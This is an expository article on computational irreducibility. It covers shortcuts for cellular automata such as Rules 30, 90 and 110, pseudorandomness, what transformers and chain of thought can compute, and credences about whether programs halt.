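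Zwirn and Delahaye listed some candidates for irreducibility, including 2^n written in decimal, the nth prime, Rule 30 and Rule 110, but they did not prove that any particular system is irreducible. The first two have shortcuts, so even people who study irreducibility can overlook one. We can find 2^1000 by squaring 2^500, so 2^n takes only about log n multiplications, and Zwirn's later paper makes the same point about powers of 3. In 1985, Jeffrey Lagarias, Victor Miller and Andrew Odlyzko published a method that counts the primes up to x in about x^(2/3) steps, without finding them all. A search using these counts can then find the nth prime.

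### Rule 90 and Rule 30

In Rule 90, a cell becomes black exactly when one of its two neighbors is black and the other is white. If black is 1 and white is 0, the new value is the sum of the two neighbors mod 2 (the remainder after division by 2). When the pattern starts from a single black cell, a cell's value after n steps is therefore the number of routes to it from that first cell, mod 2, where a route goes one place left or right at each step. A route that ends k places to the right of the first cell has (n + k)/2 moves to the right, so there are C(n, (n + k)/2) such routes, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. If n + k is odd, there are no routes, and the cell is white.

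After 6 steps, the cells at even distances from the center are:

| Offset from the center | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of routes | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Cell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The cell at offset 2 is black because C(6, 4) = 15 is odd, and the center cell is white because C(6, 3) = 20 is even.

For large n these numbers are enormous, but we only need to know whether they are odd. Édouard Lucas proved that C(n, m) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where m does. In binary, 6 is 110, 4 is 100 and 3 is 011, so C(6, 4) is odd and C(6, 3) is even. A million has only 20 binary digits, so we can find the color of any cell in row 1,000,000 by comparing 20 pairs of digits instead of making about a trillion updates. The theorem also implies that exactly 128 of the 2,000,001 cells in that row are black, because a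 million has seven 1s in binary and 2^7 is 128.

This works because Rule 90 only adds cell values mod 2. If the first row has several black cells, we can work out the pattern that each would produce alone and add the patterns mod 2. Under Rule 30, a cell's new value is p + q + r + qr mod 2, where p, q and r are the current values of its left neighbor, the cell itself and its right neighbor. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which also has a shortcut. The product makes the effect of one cell depend on the others, so adding the separate patterns no longer gives the right result.

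Nobody has found a shortcut for the center column of Rule 30 or proved that there is none. Wolfram's three prize questions ask whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell takes at least about n steps. All three were open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*.

There has been some progress on the first. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column can become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proved that no column can stay one color forever if the first row has at least one but only finitely many black cells. In Rule 30, a column and everything to its right determine everything to its left, and a constant column would require infinitely many black cells on the left. We still don't know whether the center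 column could end up alternating between black and white. If it became periodic, there would be a shortcut, because we could find any later cell from its place in the cycle.

Another possible shortcut is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, that reads the binary digits of n and outputs the color of the nth center cell. It would need only about log n steps. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that any such automaton that starts with the last digit needs at least 8,191 states. This excludes simple shortcuts like the one for Rule 90, but a larger automaton could still exist.

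Some parts of the Rule 30 pattern do have shortcuts. The cells at a fixed distance from the right edge form a diagonal, and each one is the same as the previous cell or its opposite, depending on two diagonals closer to the edge. If those two repeat every 2^a rows, this one repeats every 2^a or 2^(a+1) rows, so we could look up any of its cells in a table. But the periods soon become very long. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler gives 4,194,304 rows for the 54th diagonal, and each new cell in the center column lies on a diagonal farther from the edge.

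A lookup table can also save a little work on the whole pattern. Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, apply a rule to every possible block of 2k + 1 cells, record the color of the middle cell k steps later, and use the resulting table to jump k rows at a time. With k proportional to log n, this takes about n²/log n steps instead of n², for any one-dimensional automaton. In practice the table becomes too large. They estimate that jumping 27 rows at a time would take 4.5 petabytes of memory, and that this would not overtake a well-optimized ordinary program for about 60 years.

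Running Rule 30 further, even on a much more powerful computer, could not settle Wolfram's third question, because the question is about all possible methods. Wolfram points out that most proven lower bounds on the work a particular computation needs are very weak. For example, one bound is just the roughly log n steps it takes to read the digits of n. So for Rule 30, the number of steps needed could still be anywhere from about log n to n²/log n.

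### What P-completeness shows about Rule 110

In Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbor is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbors are black. Matthew Cook proved that this rule can imitate any Turing machine, given a starting row that encodes the machine and its tape. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that a polynomial number of steps is enough for the imitation. Cook recalls in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) that people first thought it would take exponentially many.

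P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. NC is the class of yes-or-no problems that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in the logarithm of that length. A problem in P is P-complete if every problem in P can easily be translated into it, so if any P-complete problem is in NC, every problem in P is too.

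As Woods and Neary explain in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), predicting t steps of Rule 110 from a given starting row is P-complete. Here t is written as a row of t marks, so running the rule for t steps counts as polynomial time. If NC is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, no polynomial number of processors can always predict Rule 110 in time polynomial in log t. Rule 90 is easier to predict in parallel, because each of its cells is the sum mod 2 of certain cells in the starting row, and a parallel computer can add t numbers in about log t rounds.

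*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes much further, inferring from Rule 110's ability to imitate any Turing machine that computing a cell "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts". Natal and Al-saadi's table provides a small shortcut, and a P-complete prediction problem can still allow very large ones. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata that are P-complete to predict even though they imitate a Turing machine slowly, taking n^k steps for every n steps of the machine. With k = 3, someone who recognizes the encoded machine can learn the result of a million steps of the automaton by running the machine for 100 steps.

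More precise results exist for some other systems. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* studies particles that move and collide on a grid. It shows, under another unproven assumption, that parallel hardware cannot reduce t steps to much less than the square root of t.

P-completeness also concerns only the hardest starting rows. Cook's construction uses carefully designed patterns that repeat forever on both sides, and it doesn't show that the run from a single black cell is hard to predict. P-completeness doesn't apply to every feature of a run either. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, found that some large-scale features of Rule 110 are predictable.

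For the hardest rows, at least, we don't need unproven assumptions. Rule 110 can simulate other programs with only a polynomial slowdown. If some method could always predict its state after t steps in time polynomial in log t and the length of the starting pattern, we could use it to decide whether a program halts within T steps faster than the time hierarchy theorem allows. But the time a predictor needs might still grow only as a small power of t.

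### Pseudorandom bits

A cryptographic generator is designed so that nobody can find a shortcut without knowing the seed. A generator G turns a random seed of s bits into m bits, where m is larger than s. A test is a program that reads m bits and outputs yes or no. G is pseudorandom for a given computing budget, with error ε, if every test within that budget has a probability of outputting yes for G's bits that differs by at most ε from its probability for m coin flips. In a good design, ε is tiny for any realistic budget.

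So no predictor within the budget can guess the next bit much better than chance. Suppose a predictor reads the first thousand bits and guesses the next one correctly with probability 0.6. We can turn the predictor into a test that outputs yes when the guess is right. The test would output yes with probability 0.6 for G's bits but 0.5 for coin flips, so G would not be pseudorandom with an error below 0.1.

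The same reasoning shows that the right credence is 1/2. Suppose that a reasoner has credence q that the next bit will be 1, and pays a penalty of (q − b)² when the bit turns out to be b. A credence of 1/2 always costs 0.25. For a coin flip, the average penalty is

½q² + ½(1 − q)² = ¼ + (q − ½)²,

which is lowest at q = 1/2. The average penalty for G's bits can be at most ε lower than for coin flips, because otherwise a test could compute q and output yes with probability (q − b)², which would tell the two apart. So a reasoner who always chooses either 0.4 or 0.6, however cleverly, pays at least 0.26 − ε on average. The budget has to cover both the reasoner's computation and the small amount of extra work in the test.

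This is an average over random seeds, so it does not apply directly to the center column of Rule 30, which has no seed. A credence of 1/2 is reasonable there because the two colors have been about equally common so far, and nobody who might look up the answer has found a pattern. Wolfram tried many statistical tests and some neural networks on the column and found none. For many years, the Wolfram Language used a version of Rule 30 with finitely many cells as its source of random numbers, and no user ever found a real failure of randomness. Logical inductors can learn frequencies like those of the two colors.

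Nobody has proved that any generator is pseudorandom against every test that uses a realistic amount of computing. For generators in general, such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Checking whether a seed produces a given thousand bits is easy, so if P were equal to NP, a polynomial-time method could find the seed and then every later bit. Confidence in a generator therefore depends on the belief that certain problems have no fast solution.

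### How far to trust a claim that there is no shortcut

Several beliefs of that kind turned out to be false in 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given integers add up to 0. A simple method takes about n² steps, and most researchers believed that no method takes n^(2 − c) steps for any fixed c above 0. They held a similar belief about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places, where the standard method takes about n³ steps. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An AI model at Anthropic had found the proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

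Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a text from two years earlier, which explains that people had held these beliefs mainly because many had looked for a faster method and failed. Between 15 and 20 other problems were known to be equivalent to each of the two, so failures to find faster methods for those were also evidence. The author wished for a stronger reason, like the one for believing that P is not NP. A fast method for a single NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of NP, but a faster method for 3SUM would not have such broad consequences.

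Failed attempts can also be weaker evidence than they seem, because many people may have tried similar things or stopped too early. Vassilevska Williams had suspected since 2019 that some related conjectures were false. She had tried the approach that eventually worked, but with the wrong algebraic ingredients.

Later in October, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the problem is to choose true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis held that the number of steps needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above 0. It implies that P is not NP but isn't implied by it, so P may still differ from NP.

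So far, most of these discoveries have made little practical difference. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2 percent of the steps for a billion numbers. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method for 3-SAT beats brute force only with more than 10^10000 variables. Multiplying two n-digit numbers was widely thought to take about n log n steps. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a 2026 method that reduces the power of log n from 1 to 1 − 1.6 × 10^−55.

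A cryptographic generator has a large safety margin against improvements of this size. If the exponent in a search through 2^256 seeds fell by the same proportion as the exponent for 3SUM did, the search would still take about 2^255.9 steps. The refuted conjectures were about exact rates of growth, which even a small speedup can disprove. Making the seed search feasible would take a much better idea, though one could still be found. The time hierarchy theorem is proved, so no new algorithm can refute it.

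A sequence can also seem unpredictable just because nobody has guessed how it was made. Suppose a program starts its random number generator from a clock that counts whole seconds. There are only about 32 million possible starting values in a year, and a laptop can try them all.

"No shortcut" can mean that none exists or only that nobody knows one. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, prefer the second reading of Wolfram's principle. For someone choosing a credence, it is usually enough that nobody knows a shortcut. A reasoner who has no way of predicting the next bit should give each value a credence of 1/2, even if a shortcut exists. But the reasoner would be unwise to accept large bets at even odds on that bit, because the person offering them might already know the shortcut.

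## Which shortcuts a trained network can learn

If running a program takes too long, a predictor can look for a shortcut to the exact answer or answer an easier question instead. People often do the second. For example, someone who wants to know whether a bridge will hold doesn't need the position of every atom in it. How well either approach works for a neural network depends on both the program and how the network is built.

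### Predicting blocks instead of cells

Coarse-graining replaces the details of a system with a rougher description, such as an average over each small region. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried it on the 256 elementary cellular automata, the one-dimensional, two-color rules in which a cell's new color depends only on its own current color and those of its two neighbors. They include Rules 30, 90 and 110.

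They cut the row into blocks of N cells and run the rule for N steps on every possible row of three blocks. This gives a table of how the middle block after N steps depends on the three starting blocks. Then they give each of the 2^N possible blocks a label, using fewer labels than blocks, so some information is lost. The attempt succeeds if the three old labels always determine the middle block's new label. The labels then follow a cellular automaton of their own, which takes one step for every N steps of the original. If two starting rows with the same labels lead to different labels, the attempt fails, and they try another labeling or another N.

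Rule 146 is an example of how this can turn a complicated system into a simple one. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbors are black, or if it is white and has exactly one black neighbor, and the patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of three and label a block 1 if all its cells are black and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three adjacent cells are all black after some step. The middle one can't have been white before the step, because its one black neighbor would then have had a white cell beside it and turned white. So the middle cell was black, and so were both its neighbors. Those neighbors also stayed black, so the cells beyond them must have been black too. Three black cells in a row therefore require five in a row one step earlier and nine in a row three steps earlier, which is three blocks with label 1. So the labels follow Rule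 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbors were black. Rule 128 is easy to predict because a cell is black after t steps exactly when all 2t + 1 cells centered on it were black at the start.

The prediction that a block will not be all black is correct but not very informative. If the starting row is random, a block is all black after 30 steps only if 63 particular cells started black, which has probability 2^−63. A predictor can make this prediction with near certainty and still be unable to predict the color of any one cell in the block.

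Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 they couldn't were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. They don't know whether larger blocks would work for these rules or whether there is a deeper obstacle.

They could coarse-grain Rule 110, but one of their coarse-grainings is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so a label that marks only this pattern disappears after the first step. When they looked for labelings that keep more detail, they could merge only two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells. With blocks of eleven cells, they could remove 463 of the 2,048 labels.

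They count Rule 110 as irreducible because it can imitate any Turing machine, although that ability doesn't strictly imply irreducibility. Another of their examples makes the main point without relying on this inference. Each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Predicting the whole state is at least as hard as predicting Rule 110, but the digits are easy to predict. So even if a system is irreducible, some of its features may be easy to predict, because the details that make the rest hard to predict never affect them.

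A trained network might find such features without anyone choosing the blocks. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which a white cell turns black if exactly three of its eight neighbors are black, and a black cell stays black if two or three are. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate it, but one with limited computing power would do better to learn which kinds of objects appear and how they move. A glider is a pattern of five black cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a predictor that recognizes one in an otherwise empty grid can tell at once where it will be after four million steps. Exact prediction soon fails in chaotic systems, but Finzi and colleagues note that an observer with limited computing power may still learn how often each kind of state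 occurs, which is enough for a reasonable credence.

### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of its input, called a token, into a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer updates every list in two steps, first using a weighted average of information from other lists, which is called attention, and then using a small calculation on that list alone. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass applies the same number of layers to a program that runs for ten steps as to one that runs for a million.

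Theorists compare this with circuits. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, and they can have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why a single pass stays within TC0. If the transformer stores each number with about log n bits for an input of length n, the hardest operation in a layer is averaging n numbers, which majority gates can do in a fixed number of rounds. The number of layers is also fixed, so the whole circuit has fixed depth. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved this for all kinds of attention, including the kind language models use.

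Some real shortcuts fit into TC0. The shortcut for Rule 90 needs only comparisons of binary digits and a sum mod 2. Threshold circuits can do both, so in principle a network can apply this shortcut in one pass, whatever the starting row.

Rule 110 is different because predicting it is P-complete. TC0 lies inside NC, so if one fixed-depth transformer could always predict Rule 110, every problem in P would be in NC. If threshold circuits can also translate those problems into Rule 110, as they usually can for such translations, TC0 would even equal P. Hardly any theorist believes this, but nobody has disproved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) points out that theorists lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analog of P ≠ NP, but Computational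 Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof offers no technique for separating traditional classes.

These limits concern a single network that has to handle inputs of every length. If the input length is bounded, a moderate number of layers can be enough for many problems. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, for inputs of length n, a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for any problem that a finite automaton can solve while reading its input once. By their calculation, 32 layers can handle any such problem for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to 440,000. Making the layers wider instead of adding more would, under standard assumptions, require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in n. A number of layers proportional to log n would probably not be enough for Rule 110, though, because circuits of that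 depth are still in NC.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can also write intermediate text, called chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the number of layers limits how many sequential operations a single pass can perform, and that writing T tokens raises this limit to about T. How much this helps depends on how T grows with the input length n. The table combines results from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

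| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, but nothing that needs more than about n² steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A transformer can simulate a Turing machine without storing the tape if it writes one token for each step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. For example, the Turing machine that adds 0 and 0 moves right, right, left and left in its first four steps. These moves add up to zero, so the head is back on the first square. The machine last visited that square in step 1, when it wrote a 0, so the head now reads 0. The transformer can use attention both to add up the moves and to look up the symbol last written on that square.

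Chain of thought does not save computation compared with running the program. Each token requires a full pass through the network, which for the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model means tens of billions of multiplications, while an interpreter needs only a handful of operations for a simple step. The model can also take in only about 131,000 tokens at once, according to *CWM*. With one token per cell, the Rule 30 pattern would fill that space after about 360 steps. The number of cells grows with the square of the number of steps, so packing four times as many cells into each token would only double the number of steps that fit.

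The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* notes that training may not find them.

### Shortcuts for machines with few states

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how a transformer with few layers can follow a finite automaton through many steps. At each step, the automaton's current state and an input symbol determine its next state. The obvious method uses one layer per step. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps.

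Consider a token on a line of three squares. The inputs are R, which moves it right if possible, and L, which moves it left if possible. Instead of following the token, we can write down what each move does to every square, and then combine neighboring moves in pairs. For the sequence R, R, L, R, this gives:

| Moves | From square 1 | From square 2 | From square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 3 | 3 |
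| L | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R, R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| L, R | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| R, R, L, R | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rows for "R, R" and "L, R" don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them in the same layer and combine them in the next. Four moves take two rounds of combining, and 100 moves take seven. The same method works for every finite automaton, so the number of layers needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps.

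When each step has its own input, combining steps saves time only on parallel hardware, because combining 100 steps takes 99 combinations. But if every step is the same, as in a program that gets no input, it saves time even without parallel hardware. Combining the table for one step with itself gives a table for two steps. Repeating this gives tables for four steps, then eight, and 30 rounds cover more than a billion steps.

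This doesn't make ordinary programs easy to predict, because the table needs an entry for every state, and each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. Liu and colleagues' construction has the same problem, since the network's width grows with the number of states. The method works well for a counter or a traffic light but is useless for any but very short rows of Rule 30.

Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers is enough to simulate a large class of automata, however long the input is. The simplest example is parity, where the state is a single bit and each 1 in the input flips it. One layer can average the inputs to find how many 1s there are, and then work out whether that number is odd. The exceptions include the automaton that tracks five objects as they are reshuffled. A fixed-depth solution for it would mean that TC0 contains every problem that logarithmic-depth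 circuits with two-input gates can solve, which most theorists doubt. Rahmani's test of the Code World Model, which repeatedly reshuffled five variables, was a task of this kind.

Training often finds such solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random inputs of length 100. For every automaton, including the one with five objects, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences. Other runs did much worse, and more complicated automata needed more layers. The networks can't have memorized the answers, because they saw at most a million of at least 2^100 possible sequences.

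But the solutions were fragile. Fewer than one in a million random 100-bit sequences has under 25 or over 75 ones, so a network that counts the ones and looks up whether the count is odd gets almost no practice with counts outside that range. Accuracy on parity fell when the share of ones moved away from one half, and it dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a stored state, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests. So did transformers that had learned to write down each state and to attend mainly to recent text. Working step by step takes longer, but it doesn't depend on having seen the same count in training.

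### Networks trained on cellular automata

Cellular automata make good tests because anyone can compute the right answer. Guo and Liu (2026) review the earlier work in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* Gilpin showed in 2019 that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter everywhere on a grid, can represent cellular automaton rules exactly. But in 2021 Springer and Kenyon found that these networks had difficulty learning even the Game of Life. Later studies, such as Berkovich and Buehler's 2025 work on the transformer LifeGPT, reported very high accuracy, though usually for single cells or a single step. When Guo and Liu adapted LifeGPT to their own test, it got 99.8 percent of cells right, but only 64 percent of its runs were fully correct.

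The test uses a grid of 8 by 8 cells whose edges wrap around. A cell's next color depends on its own color and on how many of its eight neighbors are black. That makes 18 cases and 2^18 = 262,144 possible rules, including the Game of Life. The network receives eight successive grids and has to produce the next eight, and it succeeds only if all 512 cells are right. In one version, the rule is always the Game of Life. In another, the rule never occurred in training, so the network has to infer it from the eight grids it receives.

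| Network | Parameters | Correct runs, Game of Life (%) | Correct runs, unseen rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 116,000 | 100 | 18.9 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 166,000 | 100 | 25.8 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 925,000 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 6.58 million | 100 | 52.7 |
| Diffusion | 86,000 | 24.9 | 0 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, with neighborhoods added | 167,000 | 100 | 99.9 |

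The convolutional network and the transformers easily carried out rules they had been trained on. Inferring a new rule was harder, and larger networks did not always do better. The transformer did better when its input included each cell's neighborhood from one step earlier, which puts each case of the rule next to its outcome. Another design that pairs cases with outcomes made no errors on unseen rules, with only 2,600 parameters.

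On unseen rules, the convolutional network got 96.3 percent of the cells right, and almost one run in five was fully correct. If its errors had been independent, only about one run in 240 million would have been fully correct. So the errors must come in clusters, probably because the network gets some rules right and others wrong. A high score per cell is therefore weak evidence that a particular run is right.

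The diffusion model is the only one in the table that doesn't work step by step. It starts with noise and refines all eight future grids together, so later grids depend on earlier ones that are still changing. Guo and Liu also tested a deeper diffusion model on the Game of Life, and it got 42.2 percent of runs right. When they made it finish each grid before starting the next, without changing its weights, it got 99.9 percent right.

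So the successful networks learned to simulate, over only eight steps, and none learned a shortcut. The same distinction matters for Rule 30. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained transformers on several rules, including Rules 30 and 106, while withholding feedback on every cell whose neighborhood showed certain patterns. A wrong guess about such a cell still caused visible errors from the next step on, and transformers could learn the missing cases from these errors. But a network that knows all eight cases of Rule 30 still has to run the rule, just as a person would.

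### Accuracy and confidence over long runs

There are two ways to score a network that predicts a run step by step, and *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) uses both for transformers on unseen automaton rules. One gives the network the true history before each prediction. The other makes it continue from its own predictions, as it would have to in practice, so only this method shows how errors build up.

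Suppose a program keeps a single bit, and a network that tracks the bit makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the other steps. A mistake turns a right value into a wrong one, or a wrong one back into a right one. The probability that the bit is right after t steps is then

½(1 + 0.98^t),

which is about 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.57 after 100 and 0.501 after 300. The network's stated confidence need not fall at all. At each step it gives a probability for the next value on the assumption that everything it has written so far is correct. If it is well calibrated for single steps, it will still report 0.99 at step 300, when its answer is worth no more than a coin toss.

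How fast accuracy falls also depends on the program. On the line of three squares, the moves R, R, L, R lead to square 3 from anywhere, so they erase any mistake about the position. In Rule 30, a mistake persists because changing a cell's left neighbor always changes the cell's next color. A single wrong cell therefore starts a line of errors that moves one cell to the right at every step. Reshuffling five variables never erases a mistake either.

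One way to get a better credence is to sample many complete runs from the network and count how often each final answer comes up. If the network's mistakes are random, longer runs will disagree more, and the credence will fall as it should. This doesn't work for mistakes the network makes every time. In one of Guo and Liu's improved networks, every imperfect training run had failed to learn one of the two rarest cases of the rule, each of which comes up in about 0.2 percent of cells. Many samples from such a network could agree on a wrong answer.

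A network that answers directly, without writing out the steps, can be overconfident for a different reason. Training penalizes misplaced confidence only on the kinds of runs in the training data. If a parity network has been trained only on sequences of 100 bits, it has had no feedback on its confidence for sequences of 1,000. The safest check is to measure the network's accuracy at several lengths for which the true answer can still be computed. If accuracy has already dropped to the base rate (the accuracy of always giving the most common answer), there is little reason to trust the network on longer runs.

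## Starting from how often programs of a kind halt

Someone who knows only a program's kind can start with the base rate, the fraction of programs of that kind that halt, as their credence that it will halt. If the program then runs for a while without halting, the credence should fall, because some of the programs that halt would have done so by then.

Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, describe a toy machine whose programs are three bits long. Of the eight possible programs, two halt at step 1, and one each at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16. The other two never halt. For a program picked at random, the credence that it will halt changes like this:

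| Steps without halting | Programs still running | Of these, programs that will halt | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In general, let h be the base rate and S(t) the fraction of halting programs that need more than t steps. After t steps without halting, the credence should be

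h S(t) / (h S(t) + 1 − h).

In the toy example, h is 3/4 and S(5) is 4/6, which together give 2/3. For a large class of programs, nobody can find h and S just by running them all, since some may halt later than anyone is willing to wait. The values have to come from a theorem, an assumption or a sample.

### Random machines on a tape with an end

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider Turing machines with n states and the symbols 0 and 1. The tape starts blank and has a left end but no right end, and the head starts on the leftmost square. If the head moves left from there, it falls off, and the run ends without reaching the halting state. To pick a machine at random, we fill in each of the 2n entries of its table with a random symbol, direction and next state, which may be the halting state.

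Hamkins and Miasnikov proved that a simple procedure settles whether a Turing machine with n states halts, for a share of machines that approaches 100 percent as n grows. The procedure runs the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or repeats a state. With only n states, the machine does one of these within n steps. If a state repeats, the procedure gives no answer, because the tape may have changed and the machine may not be in a loop.

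The proof starts from the fact that, when n is large, a machine with n states rarely revisits a state early in its run. After j steps it has been in at most j + 1 states, so the chance that the next state is one of them is at most (j + 1)/(n + 1). The chance that it enters the halting state is even smaller.

Whenever the machine enters a new state, it uses a table entry it has not used before. That entry is equally likely to send the head left or right, regardless of the earlier steps. So until a state repeats, the head follows a random walk, and George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually falls off the end of the tape with probability 1. We can therefore choose a number of steps k within which the walk almost certainly falls off, and then choose n so large that the machine almost certainly doesn't repeat a state within k steps.

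Half of all machines fall off the tape at the first step, and a random walk has only about an 8 percent chance of lasting more than 100 steps. A machine with a million states has at most about a 0.5 percent chance of halting or repeating a state within 100 steps, so at least 91 percent of such machines fall off within 100 steps. The remaining share shrinks slowly, though. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) surveys such results and reports a proof that no method can make this share shrink exponentially fast as n grows.

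For large n, then, the base rate of halting in this class is close to 0, or close to 1 if we count falling off the tape as halting. Either way, most machines the theorem covers stop before they have computed anything.

The argument fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, because the head can't fall off the end. Machines whose tables have no transition to the halting state, like the one that prints 0101 forever, are still easy to settle. They make up about 1/e², or 13.5 percent, of n-state machines when n is large, and (6/7)^12, or about 16 percent, of six-state machines. Antihydra isn't one of them, or we would know that it never halts. Hamkins and Miasnikov asked whether some method can settle most machines with a two-way tape. In 2015, *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, by Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, still described the question of whether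 a method can settle almost all of them as open.

### Assuming how long halting programs run

Calude and Stay instead assume a probability distribution over the possible runtimes 1, 2, 3 and so on. They draw an N-bit program at random and, separately, a time from this distribution. A computer must be able to calculate both the distribution and how fast its tail shrinks. For any k, we can then compute a time T such that the probability of drawing a time after T is below 2^−k. Calude and Stay conclude that if a program has not halted by time T, the probability that it ever will is below 2^−k.

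Because they draw the time separately from the program, their calculation bounds the chance that a randomly drawn late time is when the program halts. It gives a credence about the program only if the distribution of times describes how long halting programs actually run. Calude and Dumitrescu (2018) use such a distribution in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*. The formula above then applies, with S(t) as the total probability of all times after t.

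Suppose half of the programs in a class halt, so h = 1/2. The table shows the credence that a program will still halt under three computable assumptions about S(t).

| S(t) | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps | Steps until the credence is below 2^−20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2^t | 0.001 | about 10^−301 | about 10^−301,030 | 20 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,048,575 |
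| 1/(1 + log₂(t + 1)) | 0.18 | 0.084 | 0.046 | about 2^1,048,574 |

If S(t) = 1/(t + 1), the credence after t steps is 1/(t + 2), the earlier example of a credence that converges to the truth.

Calude and Stay argue that the choice of distribution matters little in the limit, since every distribution makes most long times rare. But the choice greatly affects when to stop waiting. The times in the last column range from 20 steps to a number of steps with more than 300,000 digits.

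The distribution that Calude and Stay use as an example gives time i a weight of at most 2^−i, divided by a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. If that constant is 1/8, then 24 steps are enough for k = 20. The adding machine takes 26 steps to add ten to a number. After 24 steps, someone who used this distribution to predict its runtime would be almost certain that it never halts, but it would halt two steps later.

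A reasoner who can't choose between the three assumptions in the table could give each a probability of one third. If the program is still running after a million steps, the credence that it will halt is then about 1.6 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the assumption with the slowest tail, because under the other two a halting program would almost never run that long. So giving even a modest probability to very long runtimes keeps the credence from becoming negligible.

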